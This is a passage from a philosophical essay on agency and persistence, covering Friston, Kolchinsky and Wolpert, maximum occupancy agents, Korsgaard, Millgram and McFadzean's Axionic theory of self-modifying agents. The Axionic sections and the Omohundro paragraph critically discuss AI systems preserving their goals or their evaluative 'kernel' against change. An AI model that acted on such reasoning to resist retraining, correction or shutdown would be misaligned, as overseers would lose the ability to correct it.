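Friston and his colleagues have since distinguished several kinds of system within the theory. The kind that best fits agency, which they call "strange", has internal states that its actions do not directly affect, so we can describe it as inferring its own actions from its senses. This distinction separates some systems from pendulums. But it concerns how states influence one another, and an engineer could presumably build a machine with the right pattern of influences out of parts that never decay. If Nave is right that decay is what matters, the new distinction is drawn on the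 wrong basis. However, her objection doesn't refute the principle as physics, because the principle would still be true of cells even if it were also true of pendulums.

### What a system needs to know to survive

A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, in the engineer's sense that knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other, but the rock has no use for that information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, aim to distinguish this kind of correlation from information that is meaningful to the system that has it. They define meaningful information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its existence. Another common method starts from a goal, so that news of tomorrow's share prices is meaningful to a trader because it helps her make money. Kolchinsky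 and Wolpert object that the goal then comes from whoever is analysing the system.

Their test is to scramble the correlations between system and environment and see whether the system lasts as well as before. They give three examples:

- If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled to dust after a year as if we had left them alone.
- If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm sea under cool air, they will be in much the same condition an hour later.
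- If we move birds that have hidden food to other parts of the forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

The hurricane and the bird both need a constant supply of energy, but only the bird needs to know where its supply is. The test therefore distinguishes them, whereas the free energy principle, on Nave's reading, does not.

To measure how well a system has lasted, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a "viability function", for which they choose negative entropy:

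*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of finding the system in state *x* at the end of the period. *V* is high when the probability is concentrated on a few states and low when it is spread over many. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2<sup>46,000,000</sup> to 1, so a bacterium that could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead.

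Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is alive, because the probability could be concentrated on a few dead arrangements. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a high value of *V* doesn't guarantee that a system has kept its identity. They also accept that the scientist chooses the viability function.

A small simulation shows how to count meaningful bits. Food is put at random in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. Its knowledge amounts to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left (a probability of 0.2), at the far right (0.2) or within reach (0.6). That takes about 1.37 bits, and scrambling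 the other 0.95 bits doesn't affect its survival. If we scramble everything, some agents go the wrong way and starve, and after five steps the entropy is about 22 bits higher.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining agency by meaningful information, so that a system is more of an agent the higher it scores on some measure of that information. They leave open which measure to use. One is the *value* of the information, meaning the change in viability it causes. Another is the *amount*, which counts every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it has information with negative value, but the amount can still be large. The mutant may therefore be as much an agent as a normal bacterium if agency depends on the amount, but it isn't an agent if agency depends on the value. Using value would also mean that a honeybee's knowledge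 of where to sting lowers its agency, because stinging can kill the bee.

The equations contain no goal, and researchers can use the theory to assess a system without assuming that it wants anything. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe self-maintenance as a "fundamentally intrinsic goal" of autonomous agents, and they call information meaningful because it serves that goal. Their view is closer to the derived-goals claim than to the no-goals claim.

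### Acting in order to keep acting

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function favours an agent that sits still over one that wanders, because wandering spreads the probability of where it will be. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. On their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. Food and safety matter only because a starved or captured agent can't do anything else. The value of being in a state *s* is

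*V*(*s*) = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>(*αH*(*A* | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *βH*(*S*′ | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>))]

*H*(*A* | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it is equally likely to do either of two things. *H*(*S*′ | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the entropy of the next state. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each entropy counts, and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later entropy count for less. A dead agent's only "action" is to stay dead, so its value is 0.

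When *α* is 1 and *β* is 0, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*γV*</sup>, where *V* is the value of the state it leads to. The forager from viability theory, for example, has up to 4 units of energy and moves between a nest and a field. With *γ* at 0.9, a forager in the field with 4 units eats about 60% of the time and walks home about 40%. With only 1 unit, it eats about 99% of the time. The forager seeks food much more when it is low on energy, even though nobody gave it the goal of finding food.

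In the remaining 1% of cases, the agent dies on the walk home. A higher *γ* makes this rarer but never rules it out, because the formula gives every available action some chance of being chosen. This agent accepts a small risk of dying in exchange for variety, so survival is not a constraint for it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agents with agents rewarded for eating or staying alive. In most cases, they made the rewarded agent act at random often enough that its average lifespan matched that of their own agent.

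| Simulation | Maximum occupancy agent | Rewarded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with a food source in each | Explores all four rooms, but heads straight for food when its energy is low | Stays near one food source most of the time |
| A mouse, a cat and one food source | Leads the cat round an obstacle to free the food, about equally often in each direction | Goes clockwise about 90% of the time |
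| A cart with a pole that must not tip too far | Swings the pole from side to side | Keeps the pole nearly upright |
| A four-legged robot that must not fall over | Walks, jumps and spins over long distances | Makes much shorter trips, often with little movement |

In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet, and the pet's position counted as part of the agent's state. The agent left the fence open about half the time when only the variety of its actions mattered, and almost all the time when the variety of states mattered equally. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would have the same reason to release anything that moved unpredictably.

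Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extended the comparison to agents that can't see whether food is available until they reach it. On a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, the maximum occupancy agent switched between the two sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs about the food. Active inference agents and agents that maximise empowerment mostly stayed near one source.

These experiments show that seemingly purposeful behaviour can arise without a reward for food or survival. They are weaker evidence that animals work this way. The main advantage of the maximum occupancy agents is more varied behaviour, which is what they were built to maximise. A rewarded agent without the added random moves would presumably have lived longer in some of these worlds.

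The principle removes particular goals, but the agent still has a goal in the general sense that it maximises an objective. This objective is unusual because the reward for an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it, whereas a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that rarely walks home gets a higher reward for doing so than one that always does.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) presents the maximum occupancy principle as an inversion of the usual picture because it treats rewards as a means of staying alive to explore. But survival is also a means under this principle, as it is on the standard view of agency. An agent that could get more variety from a shorter life would choose the shorter life, so the principle isn't strictly a persistence account.

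### Entropy without self-preservation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, regards maximum occupancy, empowerment and active inference as versions of constrained entropy maximisation. Living things tend towards variety and change, and constraints such as their bodies, their knowledge and their specific values channel that tendency. Empowerment, for example, rewards variety in an agent's future states under the constraint that the agent's actions determine which one occurs.

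Kiefer compares life to a campfire. The person who builds it arranges the wood so that air can enter at the bottom and smoke can leave at the top, but the burning sustains itself and spreads. He argues that genes and other constraints likewise shape an organism's activity but are not its source. He finds it implausible that animals plan for variety over an infinite future, as the maximum occupancy equation implies, and thinks instead that random fluctuations of their physical parts drive their behaviour directly.

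Kiefer therefore denies that programs on ordinary digital computers have motives of their own, because such computers work only by suppressing the fluctuations of their parts. The maximum occupancy agents follow the equation and act in varied ways, but they run on digital computers, so Kiefer would call them simulations of agents. His reason is what they are made of rather than what they maximise, so his conclusion needs more than the mathematics of entropy.

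He also denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least if we understand the self narrowly. He thinks the basic drive is towards free movement, and that it maintains any particular form only for a time, as if out of momentum. He regards rigidly preserving one local structure, whatever the consequences, as characteristic of cancer. His view makes it easier to understand a person who dies for a cause, or one who deliberately changes her own habits and desires. An agent with a fixed objective, by contrast, would judge every proposed change to itself by the objective it already had.

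"Entropy" has at least two meanings in this argument. The maximum occupancy principle concerns the variety of an agent's future actions. Kiefer also means the entropy of the universe, which organisms increase by using up energy. More of one doesn't always mean more of the other. A forest fire releases far more energy in an afternoon than a deer does in its life, but the deer has far more options. If the basic drive of life is to increase the entropy of the universe, then everything that burns or cools has that drive too.

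Kiefer recognises that his account of life is so minimal that it seems to exclude nothing. To separate agents from other things, he relies on a coherent controller that organises itself at the right scale. But a controller is held together by its constraints, so identifying which systems are agents again depends on some form of self-maintenance.

Of the physical theories, Kiefer's comes closest to the no-goals claim, because its basic drive isn't directed at any particular outcome. His theory still includes goals, however. He describes satisfying specific goals as a downstream effect of an organism producing itself, which is the derived-goals claim, and he calls free movement the fundamental "desire" of life.

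### Persistence as a filter on objectives

The preprint *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, argues in the other direction, from persistence to objectives. It measures the information in a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones contain very little information by this standard, because a short program can print them. Two things share information if knowing one lets us write a shorter program for the other.

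The argument starts with a pattern that survives although the world keeps disturbing it. Something must absorb, cancel or carry away the effects of the disturbances, and the preprint calls this the regulator. According to a theorem the preprint relies on, the regulator shares information with the world and so carries a model of what it regulates. We can then interpret the regulator as if it acted using an objective and a planner. The pattern is an agent only if the regulator is inside it. A museum painting may last for centuries because the curators control the humidity, but it isn't an agent because the regulator is outside the painting.

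The preprint also distinguishes persistence that uses energy from persistence that doesn't. A regulator in a large system treats many different microscopic states as the same, which loses information irreversibly and so uses energy. An isolated atom can persist without this energy use. This is a physical difference between an atom and a cell, but it doesn't distinguish a cell from a refrigerator, which also uses energy to regulate its state.

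As with systems described by the free energy principle, a regulator can be described as if it had a purpose. Shared information alone doesn't justify that description. Tree rings share information with past rainfall, but they don't act on it. A regulator does act on the information it carries, so the description fits it better, but this still doesn't show that the regulator has a purpose.

*Pattern, Persist* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026, with an AI agent also listed as an author) explains how organisms such as bacteria can have objectives that no designer gave them. Over many generations, lineages whose objectives helped them survive remain and the others disappear, so the objectives we find today tend to serve persistence. Ruffini and Castaldo call the first part of this explanation tautological, but the explanation still predicts what kinds of objective should be common.

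Selection, however, often preserves a lineage or a colony rather than an individual. An objective that leads a honeybee to sting can persist after the bee dies. The preprint allows for this by requiring an agent to regulate itself but not to have its own persistence as its objective. Its definition therefore fully reintroduces goals, since every agent consists of an objective function, a model and a planner.

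This is a historical form of the derived-goals claim. Barandiaran and colleagues defend a different form, which grounds a cell's norms in what the cell needs now. A working protocell newly assembled by chemists would already need food to keep its membrane intact, but it would have no ancestors whose survival under selection could explain why it has the objective of feeding.

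## Persons and reasoning systems: identity as a limit on choice

A judge who refuses a bribe may explain that she couldn't take it and still be a judge in anything but name. Taking it would make her richer and wouldn't physically endanger her. Some philosophers take explanations like hers literally. In their version of the persistence account, a standpoint or a set of commitments has to persist, and this identity limits what a person can choose.

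### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

The best-known version comes from Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition. Like other critics of Davidson, she thinks that his theory leaves out the agent. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, quotes her as denying that she is "the mere location of a causally effective desire". Korsgaard's argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009) runs roughly as follows:

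1. An action belongs to the agent as a whole. If a spasm in a man's arm knocks over a glass, something in him moved the glass, but he didn't act.
2. A person can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so having the impulse doesn't settle what she will do.
3. Suppose she goes along with whichever impulse is strongest at the time and doesn't take her choice to have any bearing on other occasions. Then we can't distinguish her from the impulse that moves her. She is a heap of impulses, and a heap can't act.
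4. To be distinct from her impulses, she must choose on a principle that she takes to apply to similar occasions too.
5. Such a principle unifies her, because it determines which of her impulses count as reasons, both now and later.
6. So in choosing an action, a person also makes herself into a single agent whose action it can be.

Korsgaard calls this self-constitution and compares a person to a state with a constitution. A state goes to war when the people with the authority to decide do so by the proper procedure, not when some of its citizens cross the border and attack a village. Having such procedures also makes a crowd of citizens one state.

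The third premise is the most doubtful. A woman writing a difficult letter feels thirsty, then bored, then curious about a noise outside. If each impulse moves her in turn, she gets a drink, picks up a magazine and goes to the window. On Korsgaard's view nobody was in charge, but many people would say she acted three times and failed to finish her letter.

Korsgaard can reply that if the woman got a drink *because* she was thirsty, she treated thirst as a reason, and it would be a reason again tomorrow. Korsgaard also allows principles to be provisional, so a person can revise one that doesn't fit a new case. This makes the fourth premise easier to accept. But the woman who keeps getting up may now satisfy it too, so it is unclear how much unity an action requires.

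Berdini makes a similar point using disorders of agency. She argues that people with these disorders act even though they fall short of Korsgaard's norms, and concludes that the norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. She draws on a clinical approach in which therapists hold patients responsible for what they do without blaming them, which would make little sense if the patients weren't agents. She prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree.

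If choosing makes someone an agent, there is also a puzzle about who does the choosing. Korsgaard answers by comparing a person to a living thing. An animal's existence consists in maintaining itself, so it doesn't exist before it begins to do so. Similarly, a person facing a choice is already an agent because of her earlier choices, and the new choice keeps her one. In *Constructing Our Moral World*, Fyfe (2023) develops this connection with biology and argues that all living organisms are agents because their organisation is directed towards itself.

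The parallel with autopoiesis is close, with principles in the role of the membrane. But a cell dies when its membrane breaks, whereas a person who gives in to every impulse this afternoon can usually still write the letter tomorrow.

### Practical identity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard uses "practical identity" to mean a description under which a person values herself, such as judge, mother, Catholic or friend. Each identity brings obligations. A judge must not sell verdicts, and one who sold them without hesitation would have given up that identity even if she kept her post.

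This is how an option can become unthinkable. The judge could physically take the bribe, and people do sometimes betray their identities, but she can't see taking it as something that she, as the person she values being, could do. She doesn't weigh the bribe against her integrity, so a higher offer makes no difference, and her refusal is therefore a constraint in the strict sense.

But practical identities also supply goals. A judge has to hear cases and write judgments, and a mother has to feed her children. Korsgaard's theory therefore fits the derived-goals claim much better than the no-goals claim. Even her basic norms of agency include the rule that anyone who wills an end must take the means to it, which would not apply to an agent without ends.

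Korsgaard thinks that most practical identities are contingent, since a judge can retire and a Catholic can lose her faith. But a person can't give up the need for some practical identity, because without one she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard argues that this need commits everyone to morality. Fyfe, who defends her general approach, thinks the weakest step in this argument is the one from valuing one's own choices to valuing other people's. Korsgaard's account of agency can hold even if that step fails.

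### Why care about being an agent?

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, which means she traces our reasons for acting to the nature of agency itself. She builds into agency the task of holding oneself together, whereas David Velleman and Michael Smith, who are also constitutivists, each build in a very general goal. Velleman holds that every action aims partly at self-understanding, and Smith holds that the function of an agent is to realise its desires.

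The philosopher David Enoch objected to all such theories in 2006. The rules of chess and the aim of checkmate define the game and determine which moves are good, but they don't give anybody a reason to play it, or to play it well. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible except that it lacks whatever the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that it is failing to unify itself, the shmagent can ask why it should care.

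Enoch thinks constitutivists have no good answer to the question of why we should be agents. If there is an independent reason to be one, then agency isn't the source of all our reasons. Without such a reason, the standards of agency have no more authority over us than the rules of a game somebody just made up.

Velleman and Luca Ferrero have defended versions of the reply that nobody can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. A chess player can leave the board, but a person who asks for reasons and considers the answers is already exercising agency. Enoch responds that being unable to stop playing a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards made him play chess for the rest of his life could still ask why he should try to win.

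A different reply grants that the question makes sense and that there may be no reason to be an agent. Constitutivists want to explain why agents have reasons to do particular things, such as keeping their promises, and that explanation could succeed even if there were no reason to be an agent. This reply seems right, but constitutivists still have to show how a standard for being a good example of an agent gives that agent a reason.

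Enoch's objection is a bigger problem for a theory of reasons than for a definition of agency, because he is willing to grant that agency has standards of its own, which is all a definition needs. Critics ask why it should matter whether a living cell meets its standard, and the same question applies to Korsgaard's theory. Korsgaard can add that people, unlike cells, are able to care about meeting their own standards, but a shmagent is by definition someone who doesn't care about meeting the standards of agency.

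### The politician who changes his goals

Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, puts what he calls determination at the centre of agency. A gust of wind or a group of children may stop a ball he kicks across a car park towards his car, but if he walks to the car, he allows for the wind and goes round the children. Agents also persist despite reasons to change course. A friend of Millgram's has decided to keep some time free of work, and she exercises agency partly by doing nothing then, even though every task on her endless list comes with a convincing reason to give that time up.

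This is persistence in Nagel's sense, the steady pursuit of a target, but Millgram denies that the target has to be a goal. He describes a politician with a long-term commitment to serving his constituents and his party. Political events keep getting in the way, so the politician regularly replaces his goals and even his principles. Millgram calls what the politician sticks to a "mission", after the older use of "agent" for someone sent to act on another person's behalf.

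One objection is that serving his constituents is the politician's goal. Millgram answers that a goal is something we can work out the steps to reach, and that we stop once we reach it. The politician will never finish serving his constituents. He also keeps revising his idea of what serving them involves, so he has no stable description of the world that he is trying to make true.

Millgram's answer shows that an agent can stay on course without a represented end of this kind. The mission may still be a goal in weaker senses, because the politician prefers results that serve his constituents better and goes back to serving them after each upset. The mission persists, but not necessarily the politician, since determination might require him to resign if that would serve the party best. Millgram's theory is therefore closer to a goal-directed account with an open-ended goal than to a persistence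 account.

He argues more broadly that no way of organising an agent works everywhere. An agent guided by desires has no direction when they become irrelevant, like a social climber at a royal court after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. An agent guided by plans does badly in a failed state, where events upset every plan. An agent guided by feedback does more of whatever is going well, so it can find new goals when the old ones stop mattering, but addictive drugs can trap it by acting directly on the feedback.

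Millgram doubts that we understand the idea of an agent that could last through anything by changing how it is organised. His example is Zelig, the hero of a Woody Allen film, who fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society Zelig would fit in out of fear, and in a newly founded kibbutz out of enthusiasm for its ideals. If his reason for fitting in has changed so completely, it is hard to say that he still has the same mission.

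### Doubts about unity

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) attacks the assumption that agents are unified, or would be better off if they were. He describes human beings as "serial hyperspecializers" who adapt to a niche, such as a profession, with its own standards and ways of deliberating, and then often have to leave it.

Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies include taking his doctoral supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. The supervisor now tells him that times will improve, and the rumours are about what is happening to arrested Jews. Policies that had successfully organised the professor's life have become dangerous to him. Because people can't plan for what they can't foresee, Millgram concludes that a theory of agency based on plans and policies can be at most half of the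 theory we need.

Millgram's main target is Michael Bratman, who argues that a person's long-term policies speak for her because they help to make her the same person over time. Millgram replies that what holds a thing together doesn't necessarily speak for it. A book's covers hold it together, but the text on them may not match what the book says. A police force may hold a state together without having the authority to announce the state's views. A persistence account of persons faces the same difficulty if it infers what a person stands for from what keeps her in existence.

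He also asks where a consistent set of policies could come from. Children copy theirs from parents, television and other children, and these sources conflict. To sort the policies out, a person must already have a standpoint, which is what the policies were supposed to explain. Korsgaard can accept that people start with conflicting policies, because she regards unity as something they have to keep achieving. But the more often people act without achieving unity, the less plausible it is that acting requires it.

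### A core that self-modification must preserve

A reasoning system that could rewrite its own program might change much more than a politician does, including how it forms goals. In his Axionic Agency project, David McFadzean tries to say what such a system would have to preserve to remain an agent. A reader's study notes, *Axionic Papers*, cover 78 of the project's papers. McFadzean credits a language model, ChatGPT 5.2, as co-author of the main papers, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

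*Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025) defines an "Axion" as an agent that can modify itself only in ways that lead to futures that preserve certain features. The definition specifies no goals, values or preferences. *Boundary Conditions for Self-Modification* (2025) states the same idea as a rule: an agent may change anything except the structures that make change meaningful.

McFadzean (2025), in *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, calls these structures the kernel and gives it three parts:

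- Reflective control: no irreversible change to the agent bypasses the agent's own evaluation.
- Diachronic authorship: the later agent continues the earlier one as a result of the earlier one's choices.
- Semantic fidelity: the agent keeps its standards for judging whether an interpretation is coherent. It may change its whole picture of the world, but it must still be able to find and correct its errors.

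*The Sovereign Kernel* (2025), a post from the previous day, lists different components of the kernel: a sense of being the same chooser over time, the ability to see incompatible futures as one's own possible actions, and the capacity to revise how one forms preferences. The two lists overlap, but they can lead to different conclusions about an agent that permanently freezes its preferences. That agent would lose the last item on the post's list, but none of the paper's three conditions obviously forbids the change. *The Axionic Constitution* (McFadzean, 2025) returns to the post's list and counts freezing one's preferences as destroying the kernel. The ambiguity is serious because the theory allows everything except the kernel to change.

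The formal version uses a function *E*(*s*, *m*), which gives the value that an agent in state *s* assigns to a modification *m*. The function is partial, which means that it has no value at all for some modifications. The agent can choose only from those that do have a value:

Adm(*s*) = {*m* : *E*(*s*, *m*) is defined}

Suppose a system is considering three changes to itself. Adding memory has a value of 3, and swapping its interest in astronomy for an interest in music has a value of 5. The third change, deleting the component that evaluates changes, would destroy the kernel, so its value is undefined. The system takes up music. No reward could make the system choose deletion, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh a value of −1,000. In decision theory, the system's preferences are called incomplete.

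McFadzean's "reflective stability theorem" states that such an agent can't choose to destroy its kernel. The proof takes one line, because the definition of *E* already excludes every modification that would do so. McFadzean acknowledges this and says the difficulty lies in specifying the kernel and enforcing the restriction. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible modification, whether it preserves the kernel. He therefore proposes a checker that never approves a destructive change but may reject harmless ones. In the extreme case, it would reject everything, and the agent would never change again. McFadzean thinks this would limit the agent's capabilities but not end its agency. That is hard to reconcile with the view that freezing one's preferences destroys the kernel.

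The theorem covers only changes the agent chooses, so an accident or an attack could still destroy the kernel. An agent can also choose to hand over to an authorised successor, or to surrender, which means it stops acting and gives up control. McFadzean explicitly denies that his theory implies a drive for self-preservation, and the *Axionic Agency FAQ* confirms that an agent can coherently choose to be shut down. The kernel limits what an agent may turn itself into but does not require it to last as long as possible.

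### Is it incoherent to choose one's own end?

*The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that any agent that can coherently modify itself must preserve its kernel. To evaluate a change, an agent has to represent the resulting future self, connect its present preferences with that self, compare this future with others, and apply standards that may also be open to revision. Each of these steps uses the kernel. An agent that considered destroying its kernel would therefore be using the kernel to justify removing it, which is self-defeating according to the post.

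But it isn't generally incoherent to use a capacity in deciding to end that capacity. A parliament can vote to abolish itself, and it needs its powers only until the vote takes effect. The four steps show that an agent must have a kernel while it is choosing, but not that the future it chooses must contain one. The agent also doesn't have to regard whatever comes afterwards as itself; people who write wills, for example, compare futures in which they no longer exist.

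A defender could answer that an agent can't choose its own destruction *as a modification of itself*, since no modified agent would remain. This may be true, but the agent could still choose the same event as an ending. The FAQ allows an agent to choose shutdown, so it seems to accept that an agent can coherently choose its own ending.

*The Sovereign Kernel* also addresses apparent human counterexamples. It attributes suicide to emotion overriding reflection, so that the person never reflectively endorses it. If defenders explain every such case this way, no evidence could count against their view. The explanation is also implausible for a person who decides to die for a cause after years of thought.

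*The Reflective Stability Theorem* extends the project's argument to other agents. It claims that an agent that values its own agency must, to be coherent, value agency in others with the same architecture, because the concept of an agent applies equally to all of them. This closely resembles the step Fyfe finds weakest in Korsgaard, and it has the same weakness, since an agent can recognise that others choose their own futures without caring what happens to them.

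### Removing the parts one at a time

McFadzean (2026), in *VIII.7 — Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)*, tests a program he built to embody his theory. Before each action, the program has to produce a justification that refers to its rules. A second component turns the justification into constraints on the program's actions, and a third chooses among the permitted actions without access to the reasons. The program collects, stamps and deposits items on a five-by-five grid. Its rules sometimes contradict one another, and it has to detect the contradictions and repair the rules.

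McFadzean removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | What the component does | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Justification trace | Links each change of rules to the action and violation behind it | 0% |
| Reflection | Lets the program rewrite its rules | 5–10% |
| Persistence | Keeps the rules from one step and episode to the next | About 10% |
| Semantic access | Lets the program read what its rules mean | 0% |

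He replaced the conditions and effects in the rules with meaningless labels to remove semantic access. The program still had data on which rules had clashed and when. It carried out its actions without errors but never recognised a contradiction, so it never tried to repair one.

McFadzean counts a component as necessary if removing it cuts success to 10% or less, or makes the program halt immediately. But a program that can't read or rewrite its rules is bound to fail a task that depends on repairing contradictory ones. The tests show that this design needs these components for this task, but they leave open whether a system without them could be an agent. McFadzean doesn't claim that the results apply to other architectures.

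An earlier experiment, *VIII.3 — Coherence Under Self-Conflict*, gives better evidence that the justifications affect what the program does. A baseline system broke its rules 72.4% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with justifications. When that version bypassed its justifications, the rate returned to 72%, and when they were scrambled, the program halted every time. The difference between 72% and 60% is modest and comes from only five runs in each condition.

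### Acting only while coherent

*When Agency Breaks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies a similar idea to game theory. Standard models assume that each player has a well-defined objective and picks the best available strategy. In the preprint's models, an agent can act only while it remains internally coherent. When it loses coherence, it has no available strategy and may drop out, go back and forth between options, delay, or change its identity.

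Suppose a company promotes a union organiser to manager and then tells her to dismiss union members. A standard model compares her payoffs from obeying and refusing, and picks the option with the higher one. In a model where identity limits choice, neither option may fit who she takes herself to be. She might resign, change her mind every day, put off the decision, or come to see herself as a manager first.

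The preprint calls its solution concept "Strategic Identity Equilibrium" and presents it as an extension of classical equilibrium theory, with coherence as a constraint that changes over time. Its simulations produce dropout, oscillation, innovation and collapses that spread. This shows that a coherence constraint can generate such behaviour, but a standard model could generate some of it too, for instance if we added resignation to the organiser's options and gave it a high payoff. To support the new theory, researchers would need to find cases where the two kinds of model predict different behaviour and then check what people do.

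Millgram's work suggests a further problem. If people's policies are seldom consistent, a strict coherence requirement would leave most of them unable to act most of the time. A looser requirement would be more realistic, but it would have to specify how much incoherence an agent can tolerate.

### The argument from changing goals

Korsgaard's judge can retire, Millgram's politician keeps replacing his goals, and McFadzean's agent may adopt new ones whenever its kernel survives the change. Together these cases suggest an argument against goal-directed accounts:

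1. An agent can give up any one of its goals and remain the same agent.
2. So it can, over time, give up all its goals and remain the same agent.
3. If its goals made it the agent it is, it couldn't survive losing all of them.
4. So its goals don't make it the agent it is.

That a person can survive the loss of any one goal does not show that they could survive the loss of all of them, since a table can survive the loss of any one leg but not of all four. The claim is more plausible if the goals are replaced gradually. A woman of 70 may share no goals with herself at 7, but if she chose each new goal in light of those she already had, a continuous history of choice connects the two. Someone who woke up one morning with none of yesterday's goals would be a harder case.

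McFadzean thinks that reflective agents must revise their goals. The FAQ gives the example of an agent that aims to maximise human welfare. As its understanding of human beings moves from everyday psychology to neuroscience and molecular biology, what counts as achieving the goal may change. The agent would have to stop learning to keep the goal's meaning fixed. This claim seems too strong, because learning more about something doesn't always change what we want. A thirsty person who learns the chemical formula for water still wants the same drink.

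Some defenders of the standard view draw the opposite conclusion about goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system continues to pursue it. On this view, an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its present utility function, has no reason to switch to an easier goal. But even if an agent would choose to keep its goals, it doesn't follow that it would cease to exist if somebody else changed them. If programmers altered a chess program so that it tried to lose, most people would say that the same program now had a different objective. A theorist who identifies an agent with its preferences could insist that one agent had replaced another, but the disagreement would then be about identity over time.

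Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish the no-goals claim. An agent may need some goal at every moment without needing any particular one, just as a choir always needs singers but can replace every one of them over time and remain the same choir. Most goal-directed accounts require no more than that the agent have some goal. On Davidson's theory, for example, every action involves a pro attitude, but a person's pro attitudes can change over her life.

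None of these theories describes a clear case of an agent without goals. McFadzean's definition leaves goals out, but that doesn't mean his agent has none. The agent still ranks the admissible changes to itself and chooses the one with the highest value.

Millgram's feedback-guided agent comes closest to being an agent without goals. When its old goals have lost their point, it may have no specific goal for a while, but it can tell whether things are going well or badly and look for something new to pursue. A defender of goals will say that it still aims to make things go better, which is a goal in the minimal sense that it ranks some outcomes above others. The social climber whose court has been abolished has neither a goal he can still pursue nor feedback that would lead him to another, and Millgram expects such an agent to become apathetic or act without direction.

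The argument from changing goals also threatens the idea that practical identities make an agent who she is, because people can replace those too. If a woman can stop being a judge, lose her faith and outlive her friends while remaining the same agent, her identity must depend on something more basic, such as the capacity to evaluate and choose. The kernel is meant to be a capacity of this kind. But an identity that survives so much change rules out very little, and having a kernel doesn't rule out taking the bribe as being a judge does. McFadzean accepts this consequence in *The Axionic Constitution*, which doesn't guarantee benevolence and allows that an agent faithful to a destructive authority would act destructively on its behalf.

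## Whether persistence is itself a goal

A system that keeps itself in existence seems to have at least one goal, which is to stay in existence. This objection applies to every version of the persistence account. If it is right, the account is a goal-directed one that gives every agent the same goal, which contradicts its claim to define agents without goals.

The objection that persistence is itself a goal fails if a goal has to be something the agent represents, since a bacterium doesn't represent its own survival. The objection is stronger if goals are rankings of outcomes, because critics can then write down an objective that rewards survival and work out what a system pursuing it would do.

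### Survival as a reward

Suppose we give the forager that moves between a nest and a field a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, including the present one, and multiply each later reward by 0.9 for every step it lies in the future. If the forager lives for ever, its total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If it is alive for only *T* steps, its total is (1 − 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>)/(1 − 0.9), which is always less than 10.

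A permitted action keeps the forager in the viability kernel, where it can survive forever, so the action is worth 10. Any other action leads out of the kernel to certain death, so it is worth less. The optimal actions in every kernel state are therefore exactly the permitted ones. With 2 units in the field, for example, eating is worth 10 and walking home is worth 1.9, because a forager that walks home survives only one more step. With 3 units at the nest, staying and walking are both worth 10, so the reward doesn't rank them, just as the permission rule doesn't. The same proof works for any deterministic world with finitely many states and any discount factor between 0 and 1.

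The two descriptions differ only when the forager is doomed. With 1 unit at the nest, it has no permitted action, but staying and walking are both optimal, each worth 1. In a richer world, a doomed animal might choose between dying tomorrow and dying next week. An animal that maximised this reward would choose next week, but the requirement to stay in the kernel would not rank the two options.

Most agents do more than survive, so survival can compete with other rewards. Suppose the forager has 2 units of energy and would get a one-time bonus of 20 for walking home now. Walking home is then worth 21.9 and eating is still worth 10, so a reward maximiser walks home and dies. We can prevent this by adding a penalty for death. Death comes two steps later, so a penalty of *p* is discounted to 0.81*p*, and any *p* above about 14.7 makes eating the better choice.

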